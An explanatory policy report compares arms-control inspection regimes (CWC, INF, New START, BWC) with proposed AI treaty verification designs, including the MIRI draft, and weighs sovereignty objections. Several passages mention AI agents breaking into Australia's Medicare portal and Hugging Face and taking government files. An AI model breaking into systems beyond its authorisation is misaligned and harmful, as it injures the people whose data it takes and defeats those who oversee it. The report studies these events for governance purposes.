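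Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any location, declared or not. If state B believed that state A was making a nerve agent at a pesticide plant, for example, it could request an inspection of the plant. The deadlines that apply after the inspectors arrive would run from when they reached an agreed point of entry in state A, such as an airport.

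| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | B describes the suspected breach to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 states. |
| Next 12 hours | The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority of all its members; A and B take no part in the vote. |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells A which site the inspectors will visit. |
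| By hour 12 after arrival | A starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| By hour 24 | A accepts the boundary that B requested or proposes another. |
| By hour 36 | A brings the inspectors to the site, where they can monitor the exits. |
| By hour 108 | After up to 72 hours of negotiation over the boundary, A must let the inspectors in. |
| Next 84 hours | The inspectors examine the plant, unless A agrees to give them longer. |
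| Within 72 hours of their return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report. |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | They submit a final report, after A has seen a draft and commented on it. |

State A has no right to refuse the inspection, but managed access gives it some control over what the inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. If the site has many similar rooms, State A can ask the inspectors to choose some at random. If it keeps them out of a laboratory, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way, perhaps by showing them the ventilation system or the delivery records.

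The state requesting an inspection can send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The Council considers the inspection report and may also decide whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. If so, that state might have to pay part of the cost.

No party requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and there is no public record of a request since. One reason is that an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused state. That state has at least five days between learning the location and having to let inspectors inside, and it could use that time to move equipment. The requesting state may also have to reveal secret intelligence to explain its request, and it risks a retaliatory request against one of its own facilities.

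Governments have usually found less confrontational options than challenge inspections. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to analyse samples on British territory and did not ask to inspect sites in Russia. The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more a first request would look like a serious accusation. American law also allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right. Other governments could cite this law if the United States ever asked to inspect them.

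The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a government can't be sure nobody will ever use it. But its history suggests that an AI treaty shouldn't rely on accusations to get inspectors into a data centre.

### American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as a form of spying. This changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each allowed the other's officials to watch.

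The two governments first exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked these lists, observed the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991, and could return to listed sites at short notice. The closest monitoring was at two factories. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while their Soviet counterparts monitored a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Votkinsk was still making a permitted long-range missile with a stage similar to one on the banned SS-20, so the Americans measured large vehicles and containers at the gate and used X-ray images to check that a missile was the permitted type without taking it apart.

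The United States had asked for even wider inspections but became less enthusiastic when Moscow began to accept them. American officials realised that Soviet inspectors might enter sensitive government and company sites. The final treaty therefore limited inspections mainly to listed places.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, although its ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then, the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect the other. The United States withdrew in 2019.

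New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors received a list with the number of warheads on each missile and chose one missile to check. The host opened the missile's nose section but could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. By early 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

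The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing inspections of its forces. Both countries could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

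### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It requires neither declarations nor inspections. A party can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

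From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare activities such as biodefence research and work in laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. An international body would have visited some of the declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said no amount of rewording would fix it. American officials argued that inspectors would rarely catch a violator, because a weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant and be hidden in a small building. They also said that visits could expose biodefence work and company secrets, and that the protocol might weaken export controls.

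The first argument has some force, because a laboratory can legally keep a dangerous germ, grow a large amount from a tiny sample and destroy it before visitors arrive. But supporters of the protocol never expected visits to detect everything. They expected declarations to give governments something to compare with their intelligence, and a state hiding a large programme would have had to keep many sites consistent with a false story. American concern about secrecy also had a specific basis. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed secret US biodefence projects, including one to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered this work defensive, but foreign inspectors might well have questioned it.

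Without a protocol, parties have to rely on consultations. In 1997, Cuba alleged that an American plane had released crop-eating insects over its territory in 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only made smoke to signal his position to another aircraft. Governments met in Geneva and studied the evidence but could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because so much time had passed.

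Russia requested another such meeting in 2022 over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories worked on public health. No independent body had examined the laboratories for the meeting, so delegates argued over documents that the two sides had selected. The parties again failed to agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

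In December 2022, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. They wanted it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it had not agreed on a verification system by then. Its mandate allows it to continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. In September 2025, Trump told the UN that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but he did not say who would supply its data or check its findings.

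### How AI compares with weapons and their materials

| | What inspectors can count | Civilian use | Main owners | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Electricity, medicine, research | Governments and licensed companies | Enrichment plants usually take years to build |
| Chemicals | Tonnes of listed substances | Very wide | Private companies | Some plants can change products within days or weeks |
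| Missiles | Missiles, launchers and warheads | Limited, mainly space launch | Armed forces and contractors | Years to develop, hours to move |
| Biological agents | Little of use, since small samples can grow | Medicine and farming | Universities, companies and governments | Days to grow, hours to destroy |
| Frontier AI | Chips, electricity and large data centres | Very wide | Private companies | Months to train, often minutes or hours to copy |

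AI chips are the part of frontier AI that most resembles nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that they are even easier to control at the source. One to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods covered by a group of exporting countries. Large training runs also need expensive buildings and a great deal of power, and Iraq's unexplained electricity supply at Tarmiya shows that power can be a useful clue to hidden activity.

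Belfield's comparison assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, or developers could spread a training run over many smaller sites. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium for physical reasons, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum amount of computing power for a dangerous AI model. An AI treaty would therefore have to revise its thresholds more often than the IAEA revises its own.

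Inspectors could account for computing time much as they account for nuclear material. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In 30 days of continuous use, they could perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the operator declares work that accounts for 90 per cent of this, about 10²⁵ operations are missing. The gap might be idle time or measurement error, but over ten months it could also conceal a run of 10²⁶ operations. To tell the difference, inspectors would need accurate measurements of how heavily the chips were used.

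*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, in a way that resembles the history of nuclear safeguards. Inspectors have to confirm that operators are using chips as declared, and that no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. Power meters and devices that intercept traffic between chips could help with the first task, and intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could help with the second. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

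The chemical industry is the closest precedent for inspecting dual-use technology in private hands. Inspectors enter competing companies' plants to look for weapons among legitimate products. An AI inspector would have a harder task, because instruments can recognise sarin by its known structure, while experts still disagree about which test results would show that a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that a country could comply perfectly with a technical limit that does not reduce the risk. A limit on training would also have done little to prevent OpenAI's agent from breaking into Australia's Medicare portal, since the model had already been trained.

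Plutonium is dangerous to steal and hard to replace. A trained model is more like a biological agent, because anyone who steals a copy can make more. AI companies therefore have more reason to fear inspectors than the operators of most chemical plants did. Inspections could follow the example of the OPCW, which uses instruments that report only relevant substances. A sealed computer in the data centre could run agreed tests on a model and release only the results, though both sides would need to trust the computer.

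The timetable for challenge inspections would be much too slow to answer some questions about AI. In the five days before entry, a developer could delete test records or move a model to another country, though it would have more trouble hiding 100,000 chips. An agreement could require developers to keep tamper-resistant records from the start of each training run, much as nuclear operators must keep their accounts for at least five years. Inspectors who arrived later could then still learn what had happened.

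### When states have accepted inspectors

Governments have usually accepted inspections when they expected something in return. Non-nuclear states gained access to civilian nuclear technology, chemical companies kept their export markets, and the United States and the Soviet Union could each watch the other destroy missiles. For AI, access to advanced chips might persuade countries that import them to accept inspections. That access would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and less to China as its own chip industry improves. Those two governments would need something from each other, most plausibly assurance that the other was not secretly exceeding a shared limit.

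AI agreements would also need to limit what inspectors could learn. In nuclear arms control, inspectors could count covered warheads without seeing their design. But the United States thought the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would expose secrets without showing whether states were complying. Inspectors could more easily check whether a company had exceeded a computing limit than whether its research was responsible.

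Inspections require a state's continued consent after it signs a treaty. Inspections under New START stopped while the treaty was still in force, and North Korea left the NPT after refusing a special inspection. States can prepare for a loss of access by keeping their own means of checking compliance, as the United States and Russia did with satellites. For AI, those means might include satellite images of data centres, records of chip sales and reports from employees. They would give a less complete picture than on-site inspections, but no single government could block all of them.

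Some of the preparation for inspections can begin before governments are ready to agree to them. An international group of scientists started work on detecting underground nuclear tests in 1976, twenty years before a complete test ban opened for signature. Chemical companies hosted trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. A few AI developers could similarly let foreign experts test monitoring devices in an ordinary data centre that holds no frontier model.

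## What would proposed AI treaties let other parties see?

Proposed AI treaties differ in what they would let other parties see, from a government's own account of its AI laws to the code and data behind a single training run. Under the lighter designs, a national regulator would oversee laboratories, and outsiders would examine only the regulator. The most intrusive detailed proposal, from November 2025, would put American and Chinese inspectors in data centres around the world. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. No government has adopted any of these designs.

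### Starting with reports or rules of conduct

A framework convention commits its parties to general aims and regular reports, and leaves firm limits to protocols they negotiate later. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

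Governments protected the ozone layer in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited specific chemicals and required parties to report each year how much they produced, imported and exported. The climate convention of 1992 also began with national reports, but its parties took until 1997 to agree on binding limits, in a protocol that the United States never ratified. Even under the Paris Agreement of 2015, experts must review those reports in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner".

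An AI convention could begin with reports on laws and regulators, and a protocol could later add the number and size of large training runs. Other parties would see national totals but nothing about individual models. They would also have trouble checking the totals, because training runs, unlike emissions of banned chemicals, leave no trace in the air of other countries. In 2018, atmospheric measurements revealed new emissions of a banned ozone-depleting chemical that no country had reported, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China.

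In September 2026, two experts proposed starting instead with rules on how the United States and China may use AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses in national security. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a military hotline for AI incidents, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons.

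None of these measures would let either government see what the other is training. A shared definition would still help with later scrutiny, because a complaint cannot be resolved if each side can interpret the rule differently. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

### Certifying the regulator

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. Its staff would examine whether a government had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

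The proposal borrows from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' authorities meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The airlines therefore had a commercial reason to want a better regulator at home.

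Under certification, foreign officials would see the regulator's powers, budget, staff and procedures. Only the regulator would see a company's code and test results, which makes this design much easier for companies to accept than inspection. But a respected regulator can miss a dangerous product. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of the FAA's procedures would not necessarily have found the fault in the aircraft's software. AI certifiers could reduce this risk by reading a sample of the regulator's files on particular models, though they would then see some company information.

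Certification would probably work worst where a government sponsors the leading AI project, because the regulator would be supervising its own superiors. Certification also covers only civilian AI.

### Adding an international agency in stages

Belfield's proposal also starts with national rules, but adds stronger institutions. Governments would first require risk assessments and prior approval for training runs above a set size, and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. A further step, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with companies.

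How much the agency could see would depend on the powers governments gave it. If it monitored only regulators, the arrangement would be close to certification. If it could also check data centre reports on site, it would resemble the IAEA. In the allied project, which would not include China, partners would learn about a frontier training run by taking part in it.

### Who gets access under the MIRI draft

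Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It consists of draft treaty articles with commentary, and specifies who may see what in more detail than most other proposals. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to threaten human survival. They want to postpone it, perhaps for decades. They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

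The United States and China would get most of the access. They would be the initial members of the governing Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would receive the parties' declarations and coordinate monitoring, but it "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The Council could invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive material. A party that raised a concern would get whatever information the Council considered appropriate.

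An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, divides access differently. It was published on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It provides for a yearly conference of all parties and a council of 15 members, ten of them elected. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a breach, and would then give every party enough to judge the matter. The later draft lets the United States and China rely on what their own staff have seen, which they may find easier to trust. But a company in Seoul or Paris would probably rather show its code to an international secretariat than to two governments with large AI industries of their own.

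### Training runs and chips

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues divides training runs by size:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and the government has nothing to report.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and inspectors must approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits the run, though the technical body may make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

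The report on a monitored run must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the computation. Officials may review the code and data at the data centre or through a secure system. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors may not carry away data or storage devices.

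These limits are far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They also expect the limits to become less effective as methods improve. On past trends, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what now takes 10²⁴, and developers could carry out that run without telling anyone.

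Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would submit a register listing each group's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The party would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move small groups into larger facilities.

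The draft adds continuous on-site monitoring to show what the chips are doing. This could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the operator described it correctly. If the technical body could not tell whether chips were doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off.

These rules would cover military and intelligence data centres, unlike the Council of Europe convention or the EU's AI Act. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that treating sites differently might weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

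### Researchers and whistleblowers

Limits on chips would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would ban some of the restricted research. It would allow the rest under national monitoring and could review the results.

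Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries, and the home government could attend. They could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also requires governments to declare some research, but it doesn't prohibit that research or place auditors alongside the scientists. Compliance would be harder to judge than with chips, which have serial numbers that inspectors can check.

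The draft relies on employees to report much of what inspectors would miss. It protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, officials and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent such a report. Other parties would have to offer these people asylum, whereas the Moscow Document banned reprisals but left people dependent for protection on the government they had accused. Parties could also use satellites and other intelligence methods, and must not obstruct each other's use of them.

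### Inspections and disputes

Under the MIRI draft, any party could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, much sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft's article on inspections does not exclude members from decisions about their own sites. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory.

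The chemical convention avoids this problem by giving the two countries concerned no vote. The earlier version of the MIRI treaty required only a majority of its 15-member council. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function", so the veto is a serious weakness in their draft. The veto would matter less at declared data centres, where foreign monitors would already be present, than at a site that one of the two countries had failed to declare.

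Disputes would follow a similar pattern. A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical convention allows. The Council could then order more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could not rule against either of its two members without that member's agreement.

Article XII would let a party with "credible evidence" of a prohibited project sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware as a last resort, without waiting for a ruling and even in a country that had never joined. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that hid a large run would risk these actions as well as a bad report. The draft justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter, but other governments would probably dispute that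 the Charter lets a state strike before anyone has attacked it.

### Which methods of checking are ready?

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but greater physical access can often replace them. For example, if a chip cannot securely record its own use, an inspector can monitor it on site. Inspectors could also count the chips in a declared building or confirm that they are switched off.

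Baker and colleagues count six largely independent methods for checking compliance: power sensors, network monitors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering and security features built into the chips themselves. States could soon start using the three that rely on people, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technical ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a capable state with a lot to lose from being caught. More than a year after that estimate, they had seen no significant progress towards such features. Intelligence agencies can find large data centres much more easily than small ones.

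Nobody knows how well anyone could monitor what finished models do. Scher and colleagues find it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing something dangerous, and they expect monitoring existing models to become harder as models improve. They wrote before the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, in which agents built on trained models caused the damage.

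In the most recent of these papers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research and testing with public authorities and industry.

For now, a state that wants strong assurance that another is complying has to ask for close physical access, the form of checking that host states like least. Reliable monitoring devices could provide the same assurance while revealing less. The governments most worried about foreign inspectors therefore have a good reason to fund research on these devices.

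### One training run under each design

Suppose a company in state A plans to train a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly the capacity of an H100, but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Together, the chips perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than three times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

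| Design | What A discloses about the run | Who examines it | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | At first nothing specific; under a later protocol, perhaps one more run in a yearly total | Other parties, possibly with expert reviewers | The company's name, code, data and model |
| Sisson and Jiang's proposals | Nothing, unless the model later causes a military incident | The other government, through the hotline | The run itself |
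| Certification of regulators | How A's regulator handles runs of this size, and possibly its file on this one | International certifiers | Code, data and model, except for anything in a sampled file |
| Belfield's agency | A's approval procedure and perhaps the data centre's report on chip use | The agency's staff | Training methods and the model, unless the agency gains wider powers |
| MIRI draft | The chips' location, number and connections, and what they are used for; the run itself is prohibited | The technical body, the United States and China | Whatever the inspectors do not need, though both countries receive all the technical body's information |

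Under the MIRI draft, the chips would pass 10²² FLOP after about 42 minutes and the prohibited level of 10²⁴ after just under three days. The full run would reach 35 times the limit. If the company cut the run to seven hours, or about 10²³ FLOP, it could apply for approval, but A would then have to open all the code and data to foreign officials before the run started. The other designs would allow a much larger run with far less disclosure.

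Under the strictest design, State B, an ordinary party with no AI industry, would learn little about the run. The two Council members would see its details, while B might hear only that nobody had found a violation. Under a framework convention, B would learn even less about the run, but all parties would receive the same information.

### Why a state may want a way out

A government deciding whether to accept such scrutiny knows that its view of AI risk may change. New research might show that developers can reliably control advanced models, or that the danger is greater than expected. If the treaty did not allow withdrawal, the government would remain bound by commitments based on its present estimate of the risk.

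This can keep a state from joining. Suppose a government thinks research is equally likely to show that the risk is high or low. It values membership at +6 if the risk is high, because the treaty prevents a disaster, and at −10 if the risk is low, because it has given up useful technology for nothing. The average is −2, so it stays out. If it could leave when research showed the risk was low, and lose only 1, the average of +6 and −1 would be +2.5, and it would join.

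Barbara Koremenos made a more general version of this argument in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). She found that states unsure how an agreement's benefits will turn out may choose a limited term and renegotiate later. One of her examples is the NPT, which its parties first agreed to for 25 years and then extended indefinitely in 1995.

The calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else. If a party can leave easily, its rivals have to prepare for its withdrawal, perhaps by stockpiling chips, and the treaty reassures them less while it lasts. A developer could also do much of the preparation for a large run under the treaty, then start the run as soon as its country had left.

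Scher and colleagues take this danger more seriously than the risk of keeping limits too long. Their agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible tests include years of success in aligning AI systems (making them reliably pursue what people intend), established agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Any Council member could veto loosening the limits. A country outside the agreement would by default be barred from buying AI chips, and might face Protective Actions if it began a large run. The Council could also cap chip production so that no party had a large stock ready when it left.

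A government that thinks the risk may prove low would find these terms hard to accept, while one that thinks it may prove high might find any easier terms too weak. An agreement could reduce this disagreement by defining in advance what evidence would relax the limits and who would judge it. It could also set an end date for the limits and a later one for the monitoring, so that parties could still see one another's large training runs after the limits expired.

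The length of notice for withdrawal also matters. A party can leave the NPT three months after giving notice and explaining what "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the IAEA's right to inspect it under the standard safeguards agreement ends when it leaves. Three months would be nearly enough for the whole training run in the example above. An AI treaty could require a longer notice period, during which the limits would still apply and inspectors would stay in the data centres.

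A country that left a treaty could not take back what it had already disclosed. If it had shown its training code to foreign inspectors, they would still know its methods. A government that thinks it may leave one day therefore has reason to prefer a design like the IAEA's, in which other states mostly receive the inspectors' conclusions.

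## What are the sovereignty objections, and how far do they hold?

Most sovereignty objections to AI scrutiny apply only to particular kinds of agreement, such as one that hands training code to a rival or gives two countries a veto. They are much weaker as reasons to refuse every question about what a country's laboratories are doing. The hardest objections to answer are that inspectors could take secrets back to their own countries and that a pause in development could destroy a country's technological lead.

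### Who should make the rules?

The United States objects mainly to control by international bodies. At a UN Security Council meeting on 24 September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the US also argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would itself watch the technology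 through its Department of Justice.

The argument for this position is that an international secretariat would not be accountable to American voters, who can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair", when people disagree about this even within one country. They add that a treaty limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

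However, a treaty affects Americans through those same accountable institutions. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, Congress passes the laws that companies have to follow, and American courts can strike those laws down. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices reasoned that no agreement with another country can free Congress from the Constitution's limits, and later courts have generally accepted this. The Senate can also attach conditions, as it did when the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but declined any duty to restrict free speech.

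Self-government can also be a reason for scrutiny. Australians never voted on the rules that American companies follow when running AI agents, yet one of those agents took files from an Australian government portal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council in 2025 against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies or their models, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

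The American position would be more persuasive if American institutions were making many AI rules themselves. Common Dreams discussed Kratsios's New Delhi speech alongside attempts in Congress to stop US states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such state laws in 2025, but a later House bill would temporarily suspend them. A legislature is entitled to leave an industry unregulated, but people in other countries then bear some of the risk.

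The accountability argument is strongest against a body that can change the rules after a country has joined. In 2019, for example, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added new nerve agents to its schedules without asking national parliaments to ratify the convention again. The MIRI draft would go much further by letting a technical body ban some AI research. A treaty could instead let its staff collect facts but require each government's consent to new limits, though this would make it slower to update the limits as training methods improve.

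China could make a similar objection to any design that requires a politically independent national regulator, because its regulators work under the Communist Party. A treaty that judged regulators by their competence and records would not require China to change its political system. Nuclear safeguards already work this way, with IAEA inspectors visiting some Chinese civilian plants even though China has no independent regulator.

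### What could rivals learn?

After the September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). McBride and Thierer expect that monitors would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code. They doubt that anyone would grant it, since companies have already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access.

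Inspectors have spied before. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and officials confirmed parts of the story. Many of the inspectors were on loan from national governments. That December, the UN replaced the inspection organisation with one that employed its own staff, but this could not undo the damage to trust.

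A spy in an AI laboratory could do more harm than one at a missile base, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The security objection therefore holds against the MIRI draft's rule that American and Chinese officials may review all the code and data behind a monitored training run.

The sovereignty objection is weaker against inspectors who count chips or see only the results of a sealed test, because they never handle the model weights. This kind of managed access, carried out by international staff, would answer much of the objection at civilian sites once engineers have built equipment that both sides trust.

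Even a chip count would give a rival a list of targets, a worry that the strikes on Iran also raised about declared nuclear sites. China would also worry that a register of serial numbers could show Washington which chips had reached China despite US controls. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would use inspection data to enforce US controls, and Washington would find that hard to give.

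Military data centres are the hardest case. If inspectors may only count the chips there, a government could use the site for a prohibited training run. If they may also check what the chips are doing, they could learn about weapons or intelligence work. No existing method fully solves this problem. A treaty could cap the number of chips at military sites, which would limit the size of a hidden run without exposing the military work.

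### Foreign inspectors and the US Constitution

Private companies own most of the laboratories that inspectors would want to enter. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business owner turns them away. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development is unlikely to count as one while so few federal rules apply to it. The law professor John Yoo also argued in a 1998 article that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention exercise federal power over Americans without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

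Congress dealt with most of these problems in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. American officials accompany the inspectors and first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. The government then needs a warrant from a judge, and the type depends on the inspection:

- For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough. Officials have to show that the visit follows the convention's ordinary selection rules, but they don't have to suspect the company of anything.
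- For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. The Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining them, presumably so that the inspection doesn't become a search for unrelated offences. Companies can also seek compensation from the US government if they lose property, including trade secrets, because of an inspection.

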